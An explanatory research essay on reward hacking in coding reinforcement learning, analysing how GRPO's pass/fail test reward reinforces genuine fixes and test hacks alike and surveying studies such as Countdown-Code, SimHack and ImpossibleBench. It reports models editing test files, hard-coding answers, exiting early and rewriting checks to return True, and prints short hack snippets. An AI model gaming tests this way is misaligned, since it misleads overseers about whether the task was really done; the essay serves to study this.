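# Which passing solutions a pass/fail test reward reinforces in coding reinforcement learning

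## How pass/fail tests reward a coding model, and why a hack scores the same as a fix

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring many attempts at a task and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For language models that write code, the score usually comes from running the code. Each programming problem comes with unit tests, which are short checks that run the program on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. A program that passes them all earns the reward. Researchers call these methods reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because an automatic check replaces a human judge. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists running the code as one of three standard forms of verifiable reward, along with comparing an answer with a known solution and checking that the output follows a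 formatting rule.

A program can pass unit tests without solving the problem. It may hard-code the expected answers for the tested inputs, stop the test run early or overwrite the tests. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, such a program gets the same reward as a correct one. Other features of the training process then determine whether the model shifts towards correct programs or towards exploits.

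### From prompt to reward

Take a small task. The prompt asks for a Python function `is_leap(year)` that returns True for leap years of the Gregorian calendar and False for all other years. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The test file holds three tests:

```
def test_a(): assert is_leap(2024) == True
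def test_b(): assert is_leap(2023) == False
def test_c(): assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

At the start of a training step, the training software gives this prompt to the model and draws several responses. The current model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The draws are random, so the same prompt yields different programs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the responses to one prompt form a group, and each is scored against the group's average. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

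A grading script then runs each program against the tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a minimal script for teaching. It copies the program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs pytest (a standard Python test runner) with a three-second limit, and reads the exit code, the number a process returns to the operating system when it ends. The test reward is 1 if the exit code is 0, which means success, and 0 for any other code or a timeout.

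Here are three programs that earn a test reward of 1:

```
# genuine fix
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# special-cased solution
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2024, 2000)

# early exit
import os
def is_leap(year):
    os._exit(0)
```

A passing response is a genuine fix if it does what the task intended and a test hack if it does not. The special-cased solution gives the right answer for the three tested years but the wrong one for 2028. The early exit computes nothing. When the first test calls the function, `os._exit(0)` ends the whole process, including pytest, before any assertion runs, and the grading script receives an exit code of 0.

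Another hack is to leave the function unwritten and replace the three assertions in the test file with `assert True`. This works only if the model can write to the test file and the grader runs the model's copy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a similar hack that uses a configuration file, `conftest.py`, to make pytest report every test as passed.

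Models have found subtler exploits. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description, then classified how models passed anyway. Besides editing tests and special-casing inputs, models returned objects whose equality check is always true and wrote programs that counted their own calls so they could answer the same input differently the second time. On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats, while Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

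No genuine fix can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so it shows which exploits a model will use, but not whether a model settles on a fix or a hack when both earn the same reward. The same limit applies to the training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), where a model can exit early or hardcode answers on 103 problems with deliberately wrong tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) allows both fixes and hacks. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it receives an editable problem file and an editable test file. It can find the expression, change the target to one it can already reach, or rewrite the check so that it returns True. Each option earns a test reward of 1. A second score, not used in training, records whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

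### Deliberate hacks and honest bugs

Suppose the model writes `return year % 4 == 0`. All three tests pass because none of them uses a year such as 1900. The program is wrong, but the model attempted the task and made a mistake rather than exploiting the grading.

The two cases can look identical from the test results alone. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents a set of hard programming problems and held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the reported percentages work out to nine solutions that passed every visible test and failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts that were too slow for the largest input or wrong on an edge case. Two were hacks. The other three were heuristics, which are a grey area. The study's example is a program by Claude Code that solved small inputs by brute force and printed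 0 for all larger ones, guessing that 0 was usually the right answer. Nine solutions are far too few to estimate a rate, and nobody was training these agents at the time, but the mix shows that failing a held-out test doesn't always mean cheating.

In mid-2024, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) described pass/fail feedback as potentially noisy when a problem has few tests with incomplete coverage. DeepSeek trained a reward model (a second network that predicts a score) on the test results and used that instead. Half a year later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks, including test cases, "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That may be fair in comparison with a learned reward model, but it is too strong as a general claim, since one line of Python is enough to exploit the teaching script above.

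The mathematics is simplest if we ignore intent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) counts every accepted incorrect response as a hack, including honest bugs, because the reward is 1 either way. But the model may learn quite different things from an honest bug and a deliberate hack. Rewarding the leap-year bug reinforces an attempt to work out the calendar rule, while rewarding the early exit reinforces a trick that would pass any problem with the same grader.

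### From reward to update

GRPO converts the rewards of a group into advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds a baseline, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. In GRPO the baseline is the group's mean reward, and the algorithm divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i and G is the group size. If each reward is 0 or 1 and k responses pass, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G.

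Suppose the software draws eight programs for the leap-year prompt, and three pass: the genuine fix, the special-cased solution and the early exit. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √15/8 ≈ 0.484. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

| Sampled program | Test reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 1 | +1.29 |
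| Special-cased solution | 1 | +1.29 |
| Early exit | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five programs that fail a test | 0 each | −0.77 each |

The update then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of the others. GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the policy, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from a fixed earlier model called the reference policy. A program's advantage depends only on its own reward and the rewards of the programs sampled with it.

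*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the advantage of a passing response, which is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, here √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. It would be 0.38 with seven passes out of eight and √7 ≈ 2.65 with one, so on a problem that the model rarely passes, a hack that is the only pass gets about twice the advantage it gets in the table.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive what these advantages add up to. For each response there is a direction in parameter space that most quickly raises its log-probability. Setting aside the step limit and the KL penalty, the GRPO update from one prompt equals

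σ × (average direction of the passing responses − average direction of the failing ones)

where σ is the same standard deviation, 0.484 in the example. The first average weights all passing responses equally. One of the three is a fix and two are hacks, so hacks supply two thirds of what the update moves towards. A kind of program that turns up more often in the sample thus gets more of the reinforcement, which can amplify an early lead.

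If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the test reward produces no update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator. For a policy that passes with probability p, the chance that all G programs in a group get the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight samples, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in a mathematics collection, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Researchers mostly treat these groups as wasted computation. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the fraction of problems on which every response fails and the model's relative performance.

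Groups in which every solution passes matter more for hacking. A group of eight early exits gives no update, and neither does a group of seven early exits and one genuine fix, because all eight solutions pass. Once a policy passes a problem nearly every time by hacking, the test reward on that problem does almost nothing to move it back towards the fix.

### The tied set and the hack share

The tied set of a prompt consists of all responses that earn the maximal test reward. For the leap-year prompt it holds the calendar rule in all its possible spellings, the special-cased solution, the early exit, the honest bug and, where the grader allows it, the edited test file. The average reward that a policy can expect on the prompt is

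1 × P(pass) + 0 × P(fail) = P(pass) = P(fix) + P(hack)

Expected test reward depends only on the sum of the probabilities of a genuine fix and a hack. A policy that writes a genuine fix 38% of the time and a hack 2% of the time has an expected test reward of 0.40, as does a policy that writes a fix 2% of the time and a hack 38% of the time. The hack share, the fraction of passing responses that are test hacks, is 5% for the first policy and 95% for the second.

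Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for policies that always pass. Any such policy maximizes the objective, whether it produces the same response every time or spreads its probability evenly over thousands, and the objective then has no gradient for shifting probability among the passing responses. They were considering mathematics problems, where the passing responses are different correct solutions and the worry is lost variety, but the proof uses only the fact that the responses pass, so it also covers hacks. Moya and colleagues make the point directly for hacks, assuming that the tests never reject a correct program. When tests do reject correct programs, hacks that pass earn more than those programs.

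Programs with the same test result are tied only on the test reward. A KL penalty or a secondary reward term, such as a small penalty for length, can still favour one over another.

Even when all passing solutions earn the same reward, training can change which kind the model writes. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the test reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model to repair buggy Python. The prompt told the model to correct the code and not rewrite everything, but the reward did not include this instruction. Accuracy rose, and the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports a similar drift under a reward that is constant among passing repairs, with the average repair growing from 3.94 to 8.28 edited lines. Part of that growth may have helped the model pass, since edit size and pass rate moved together early on, but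 bouts of over-editing continued after the pass rate had begun to level off. Neither result is about hacking, but in both, a property that the tests ignore changed a great deal during training.

The hack share, P(hack) / (P(fix) + P(hack)), is another such property. Moya and colleagues note that as training raises the total probability of passing, the hack share may rise, fall or stay the same, and that the average reward curve looks the same in all three cases. The question is therefore what raises or lowers the hack share when a problem's tied set contains both genuine fixes and test hacks, each earning a test reward of 1.

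## Why the more frequent passing solution tends to win

The policy rarely writes genuine fixes and test hacks equally often, and whichever it writes more often is reinforced more. Lochab and colleagues argue that this difference in sampling is enough to drive training towards a single passing solution, even though all passing solutions earn the same reward.

### How a small lead grows

The argument is easiest to follow in a table-like softmax policy. Such a policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible solution y, and the probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of the logit. The account has four steps:

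1. Frequent solutions appear more often. In a group of G responses, solution y appears G × π(y) times on average. With eight responses, a solution at 10% appears 0.8 times per group and a solution at 3% appears 0.24 times.
2. Frequent solutions receive more of the gradient. Every passing response in a group has the same advantage, A⁺, so the expected rise in the logit of y is η × A⁺ × G × π(y), where η is the learning rate.
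3. The leader pulls further ahead. In a softmax policy, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Its expected change in one step is therefore η × A⁺ × G × (π(y₁) − π(y₂)). For solutions at 10% and 3%, the last factor is 0.07. If they move to 30% and 2%, it is 0.28, and the lead grows four times as fast.
4. Rare solutions stop appearing. The chance that y appears at least once in a group is 1 − (1 − π(y))^G, which becomes small once π(y) is well below 1/G. For eight responses, 1/G is 12.5%. A solution at 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. A passing solution that does not appear gets no push of its own, and it loses probability as the logits of the others rise.

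The last step is hard to reverse, but calling it irreversible, as Lochab and colleagues do, is too strong if taken literally. A rare solution still appears now and then, and when it is the only pass in its group, it gets an unusually large advantage. To recover, it would need this to happen repeatedly while the average update works against it.

The drift depends on the current probabilities, so if chance makes the initially rarer solution the more common one, the drift favours that solution from then on. The drift also weakens as the policy improves, because A⁺, which the formula treats as a constant, shrinks in GRPO as more of the group passes. Most of the competition between passing solutions therefore happens while the policy still fails fairly often.

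How often does an update leave a given solution out? Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the answer. If the policy passes with probability μ and writes the solution in question with probability τ, the chance that a group produces an update without containing that solution is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

A policy might draw responses in groups of eight and pass 40% of the time, with 3% of its responses using a particular correct fix and 10% using a hack that passes the tests. About 77% of its groups would then produce an update without containing the fix, and about 41% would produce one without containing the hack. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the correct responses missing from a sample can become less likely in total even as the overall probability of a correct response grows. They simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of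 them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became heavily concentrated on a subset of the correct actions.

### Three correct outputs and an arbitrary winner

Lochab and colleagues tested their account in a simulation small enough to observe every probability. The policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. They tried three starting splits of probability among the correct outputs, with five random seeds for each.

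When the three correct outputs started with probabilities in a 4:2:1 ratio, the most probable one won all five runs. It also won all five when the ratio was 1.5:1.2:1, which gave it only 41% of the total probability of correct outputs, against 32% and 27% for the other two. The other two still had some probability after 300 steps. Judging by the remaining entropy among correct outputs, the winner's share was very roughly 96% in the first case and 90% in the second.

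When the three outputs started exactly equal, one of them still took over in every run. One output took over in three runs, and each of the others took over in one. The outputs do not stay equal because a finite sample rarely contains them in equal numbers. If a group contains six passing responses and three solutions are equally likely, each solution appears exactly twice 12% of the time. In the remaining groups, at least one solution gets more than its share of the update, and the next group is sampled from a policy that already favors it.

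The paper describes the wins from unequal starts as deterministic, but five runs are too few to establish that. A leader with a 75% chance of winning each run would win all five about 24% of the time. The simulation does show that a solution can win without the reward favouring it, and that two runs with identical settings can have different winners.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it with more balls of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect in both, but the feedback in GRPO is stronger. In the standard urn, each colour's expected share stays at its starting value, and the final mixture usually contains several colours. A GRPO update adds to the softmax policy's logits, which multiplies probabilities, so the most frequent solution's expected share of the passing responses rises.

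### Ten fixes against one hack

The hack share concerns two classes of solutions, each of which may have many members. The calculation below, which is not a published result, extends the drift formula to classes.

Let C be a class of passing solutions and P(C) the sum of its members' probabilities. After a small update, the logarithm of P(C) changes by the average change in the members' log-probabilities, weighted by each member's share of the class. Each member's log-probability rises in proportion to π(y), less a normalizing term that is the same for every solution. Compared with other passing classes, C therefore grows at a rate proportional to

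m(C) = Σ π(y)² / Σ π(y), with both sums over the members of C

For each class of solution, m is the average of its members' probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities. The log-odds of a hack against a fix drift by η × A⁺ × G × (m(hacks) − m(fixes)) per step.

Suppose a policy has ten distinct fixes for a problem, each at 3%, and one hack template at 10%, with the remaining 60% spread over failing programs. Together the fixes are three times as likely as the hack, so the hack starts with 25% of the passing probability. But each fix is less likely than the hack, so m(fixes) is 0.03 while m(hacks) is 0.10, and the hack's share rises.

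If the network treats the ten fixes as one strategy, rewarding any of them raises the probability of all of them equally. The fixes then behave like a single solution at 30%, which wins against the one at 10%.

We can follow both cases further if we assume small updates, ignore sampling noise and spread the failures over so many different programs that no failing logit moves much. Let a solution's weight, w, be the exponential of its logit, scaled so that w starts out equal to the solution's probability. Each passing logit rises in proportion to its own w, so 1/w falls at the same rate for every passing solution. In the first case, 1/w starts at 10 for the hack and 33.3 for each fix. When the hack's 1/w has fallen nearly to zero, its weight is enormous, but each fix's 1/w has fallen only to 23.3, which raises its weight from 0.03 to just 0.043. The learning rate affects how quickly this happens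 but not the hack share at a given pass rate.

| Overall pass rate | Hack share, ten separate fixes | Hack share, fixes learned as one strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 25% | 25% |
| 56% | 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 92% | 3% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.3% |

The two policies start with the same pass rate, hack share and tests. They end at opposite extremes because reinforcement carries over from one fix to another in only one policy.

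A real network probably falls between the two columns. If rewarding one fix raises the logit of each other fix by a fraction s of its own gain, the effective rate for the fixes is 0.03 × (1 + 9s). In this example, the fixes win when that rate exceeds 0.10, which requires s to be above roughly 0.26.

The class averages show whether the hack share is currently rising or falling, but that direction may later reverse. Suppose one fix has a probability of 12%, the other nine have 2% each, and the hack still has 10%. The class average for the fixes is 0.06, so the hack share rises at first, from 25% to about 29%. But the leading fix is the most frequent single solution, and its lead compounds. By the time the policy passes 90% of the time, the hack share has fallen to about 10%. Splitting the hack's 10% evenly among ten unrelated hacks would likewise lower the hacks' class average, from 0.10 to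 0.01.

The result therefore depends heavily on how a network groups solutions. In their proofs, Lochab and colleagues treat a "solution" as a cluster of responses that share one reasoning strategy, but they don't explain how a network arrives at these clusters. A language model has no separate logit for each program, so reinforcing one version of the leap-year rule very likely also raises the probability of versions with different variable names. It may have less effect on a version that calls Python's built-in `calendar.isleap`. The early exit is one short line with little room for variation, so nearly every successful use of it reinforces the same text.

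### What other analyses find

Not every analysis predicts that the ratio of the more frequent passing solution's probability to the less frequent one's will grow. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty when rewards are estimated from responses sampled from the starting model. They prove that the more probable a correct response is under the starting model, the more likely training is to raise its probability. They call this selection bias, and it arises because a response missing from the sample receives no estimated reward. In a sample of eight, a response with a 10% probability has a 57% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a 3% probability has a 22% chance.

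Gai and colleagues' other result, which they call reinforcement bias, assumes that the sample has revealed every correct response. Each one then gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. This resembles Lochab and colleagues' account but has a different consequence for hacking. If training doubles the probability of every passing response, a fix goes from 3% to 6% and a hack from 10% to 20%. The gap grows from 7 to 14 percentage points, but the ratio between them and the hack's share of passing responses stay the same. In Gai and colleagues' setting, only the finite sample can change the proportions among passing responses.

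In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse a choice among several good actions, which earn a reward of 1, and one bad action, which earns 0. They prove that GRPO and REINFORCE (an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm) both eventually put all probability on a single good action if there is no KL penalty and the learning rate is small enough. For REINFORCE with a KL penalty, they prove that the good actions keep their starting proportions relative to each other if training converges.

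The collapse theorem does not predict which good action wins, and it concerns training without a time limit. In GRPO, more and more groups consist entirely of passes as the bad action disappears, and these groups give no update. The final stage of the collapse could therefore take far longer than any real training run, and a run may stop with several passing solutions still in use.

Older theory often doesn't address which solution wins. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) handles ties by tracking the total probability of all optimal actions, and it uses exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) assumes a unique optimal policy in its theorem on convergence rates, because the proof technique fails when the optimization commits to one optimal action at the expense of another. Both concern how fast the total reward approaches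 its maximum. For a coding policy, such convergence would guarantee a high pass rate but would not determine the hack share. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) identifies the loss of variety as a drawback of basic policy-gradient methods and finds that Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, reduces it.

An example in the 2020 paper shows how much a head start can matter even when the rewards differ. When the best action starts with a probability of 5% and a worse action with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When these starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the worse action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

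### Evidence from language models

In their language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty and with eight responses per problem. Ordinary GRPO produced less varied correct solutions than a version with an added penalty for uneven use of correct solutions. The average diversity score, based on how many expressions in a correct solution did not appear in the others, was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.215 for the modified version.

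That is consistent with the four steps, but the experiments did not track whether the strategy that was most common at the start was the one that took over. The paper's other main measure is how often at least one of 64 attempts is correct, which can fall for unrelated reasons. Plyusov and colleagues observed this in a maze task where each problem had only one correct sequence, so one correct solution could not have displaced another. Neither study involved hacks, so applying the account to fixes and hacks is an inference, based on the update treating all passing responses alike.

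*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer test because the competing strategies could be told apart by their format. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with its own format. They then rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems and tracked which formats the models used. The models quickly converged on one format, as the theory predicts, but it was not always the one that was most common at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its responses in one code format and 28% in another, called TinyGSM. It was writing mostly TinyGSM within one pass through the training problems.

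The percentages count all responses, but the drift formula depends on passing ones. A format that the model uses less than half as often can still supply more of the passes if its answers are right often enough, and in most runs the format with the highest initial accuracy won. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the pretraining data for the more common format, that format won, even though the starting split stayed similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate at the start. Overall accuracy ended lower than in the other run. Model size also mattered, as models with a billion parameters tended to settle on answers in ordinary language, while smaller ones settled on TinyGSM.

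In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report the largest set of runs involving real test hacks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems in 325 runs, each with one of two loopholes open. One loophole let the model define the test function that checked its code. The other let it hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of all responses were hacks.

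Policies that hacked more before training did not reliably reach onset earlier, and some took substantially longer to reach the halfway mark than policies that hacked less. This counts against any rule based on the initial hacking rate alone. However, the comparison does not cleanly test the drift formula, because the starting policies may also differ in how often they write fixes. The onset measure is also broader than the hack share. In the environment with the self-written test function, it includes failed attempts to cheat and programs that solve the problem but come with a rigged test.

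The hard-coding environment is a more direct exception. Among responses that passed only the example tests, ordinary wrong programs were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. The class calculation suggests that hard-coding's successes may reinforce one another because it is a single method that works on almost any problem, whereas wrong programs differ from one another and from problem to problem. But hard-coding may also pass the example tests more reliably than a mistaken attempt, and the reported results do not distinguish between these explanations.

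Chance also matters in these runs. Deng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, with ten seeds for each. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset in one half to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, even though all ten runs had the same starting model, problems and settings.

We would expect some of this variation from small groups. Suppose a policy writes fixes 30% of the time and hacks 10%. Hacks then outnumber fixes in about 11% of groups of eight, and the update from such a group favours hacks. A few groups like this early in training can change which solution is more common, and the average drift then favours that solution. A single training run that ends with mostly genuine fixes is therefore weak evidence that the same recipe would produce them again.

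## Where the starting probability of a hack comes from

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it trains on responses the current policy has just generated. If none of those responses contains a hack, the update has no hack to reinforce. The starting probability of a hack therefore affects how it competes with the fixes and, if the hack is very rare, whether it ever appears in training.

### How often a rare hack turns up

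Suppose a policy writes a hack in one of every 10,000 responses. The probability that a group of 16 responses contains at least one hack is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%, so someone who read a hundred groups would most likely find none. But a run of 500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, samples 256,000 responses. About 26 of them would be hacks even if training didn't raise the rate, and the first would appear after about 20 steps on average.

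| Starting probability of the hack | Chance that a group of 16 contains one | Expected hacks in 256,000 responses | Chance that the run samples none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 256 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 26 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.26 | 77% |

The reward reinforces a hack most strongly when the hack is the only passing solution in its group, so rare hacks get most of their reinforcement on problems the policy can't otherwise solve.

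Still, 26 hacks are few compared with the number of problems. If the run goes through 4,000 problems four times, more than 99% of them never produce a hack at the starting rate. A hack this rare can become dominant only if rewarding it on one problem also makes it more likely on others.

A reward can reinforce a response only if the policy samples it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports an experiment on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. Four training methods all ended with a success rate of zero, including two that ran for about five times as long as the others. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four methods learned the task. The rewarded responses in this experiment were correct solutions, but the same constraint applies to hacks.

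Sampling responses from the policy before training can't rule out a low hack probability. If none of n responses contains a hack, the probability could still be up to about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A policy that produces 1,000 responses without a hack could still have a hack rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 768 hacks over the run above.

When several exploits compete, though, a modest sample may be enough to predict which one is likely to dominate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with language models as judges in place of unit tests. It used 14 families of strings that a judge might wrongly accept as a correct answer, such as the words "Thought process:" or random gibberish. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by these strings in known proportions, and then ran GRPO. They based their predictions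 on the expected number of rewarded responses per step from each family. A sample of 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one training run generates, was enough to find every family that could dominate. A sample that size would probably miss a hack that occurs once in 10,000 responses, so a hack that rare may seldom dominate when more common exploits also earn the reward.

### Countdown-Code and the 190 bad examples

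Khalifa and colleagues designed Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with editable problem and test files, to find out whether hacking comes from reinforcement learning or from an earlier stage of training. The model has to write out both files in every response, so changing the test file takes no extra step.

The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned the test reward without solving the original puzzle. This definition is unusually clear-cut because a response that doesn't solve the puzzle can pass the original check only by tampering with a file.

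The first experiment ran GRPO on eight released models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Each run made five passes over at most 4,000 problems, with eight responses per problem, or up to 160,000 responses. In 160,000 responses, a hack with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would have turned up about 16 times.

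The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that earned the test reward. This common filter can't remove test hacks, because they earn the reward too. When o4-mini failed to find an expression, it had sometimes rewritten the check, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 190, were hacks.

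After five passes over this data, the models still hacked at rates close to zero. Reinforcement learning raised those rates within about 100 steps for several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, reached peak hacking rates of 80 to 90% during training. When the researchers deleted the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout. This control is the study's best evidence that the 190 or so bad examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the later hacking.

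Llama-3.1-8B kept a near-zero hacking rate after the same fine-tuning, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that model capacity, architecture and pretraining data all play a part. The starting hack rate is a more basic factor to check first. A rate that looks like zero on a graph could be 1 in 1,000, which gives about 160 hacks to learn from over 160,000 responses, or 1 in 100,000, which gives one or two. Without a measurement precise enough to distinguish these rates, we can't tell whether the resistant models rarely sampled hacks or sampled them but didn't learn to produce them more often.

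#### Does the proportion of bad examples matter?

The researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on each. Hacking consistently rose most slowly with the 5% sets. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, so the share of hacks affected only the speed. For the other two models, it also affected the final rate. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached 45–52% with the larger shares.

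Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks is the causal factor. But they kept the size of the set fixed, so the number of hacks rose with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400, and this comparison can't separate the two. Their other results offer some evidence that the proportion matters. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% with about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% with only 100 among 2,000. However, the larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzles.

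The results for Qwen2.5-3B also suggest that honest examples in the fine-tuning set can reduce hacking. The model's hacking rate reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% when it was first fine-tuned on a set with 5% hacks. The 1,900 honest solutions in that set may have strengthened the model's tendency to write real fixes more than the 100 hacks strengthened its tendency to hack. The paper reports no repeated runs, so part of the gap could be chance.

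Moya and colleagues caution that in their experiments with two fine-tuning mixtures, changing the mixture changes both how often the model hacks at the start and how its parameters respond to later updates. The same is true of a dose experiment of this kind, so it can't isolate the effect of the starting hack share.

#### Which hack the model learns

Fine-tuning seems to affect the type of hack as well as its frequency. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to hack after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reinforcement learning alone. When each model gave its most likely response, the larger model hacked 96.3% of the time and the smaller one 60.7%. All of the larger model's hacks edited the test file, while all of the smaller model's hacks changed the target in the problem file and left the tests untouched.

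In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. It had a genuine solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57. After several failed attempts, the larger model replaced the check with a function that always returns True. The smaller model tried three sums, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 equals 175, and changed the target to 175.

In the fine-tuning data, o4-mini had also rewritten the check, so the larger model probably learned that trick from the examples. But the two models also differ in size, and the researchers updated all the parameters of the smaller model but only a small set of added parameters in the larger one. Comparing the 3-billion-parameter model's hacks with and without fine-tuning would have been a cleaner test.

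The smaller model's hack is also easy to reach by accident. After failing to reach 57, a model may write down the closest sum it found and change the target to match, so that its answer is consistent. In the example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the problem statement might contain an error.

### Able to exploit, but not inclined to

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning mostly failed to produce the hacks the researchers were looking for. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a collection called djinn with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each exploit type has a grader with a matching flaw, and a secure grader checks whether the solution works. The flaws range from accepting any program that contains a certain comment to computing the expected answers from input data that the program can alter. Each problem description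 includes a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could in principle work out the flaw.

The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the hyperparameters and the mix of exploits, and tried both single attempts and several rounds with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the responses that caused that gap were real attempts at the problem that had bugs but passed weak tests.

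EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. The unprompted rate is the one that matters for GRPO, because reinforcement learning samples from the ordinary training prompt.

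EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains the slow learning in its Qwen runs. This is a reasonable guess, but the post reports no reinforcement learning runs on GPT-OSS for comparison, and the Qwen model in the fine-tuning test was larger than the ones in the reinforcement learning runs.

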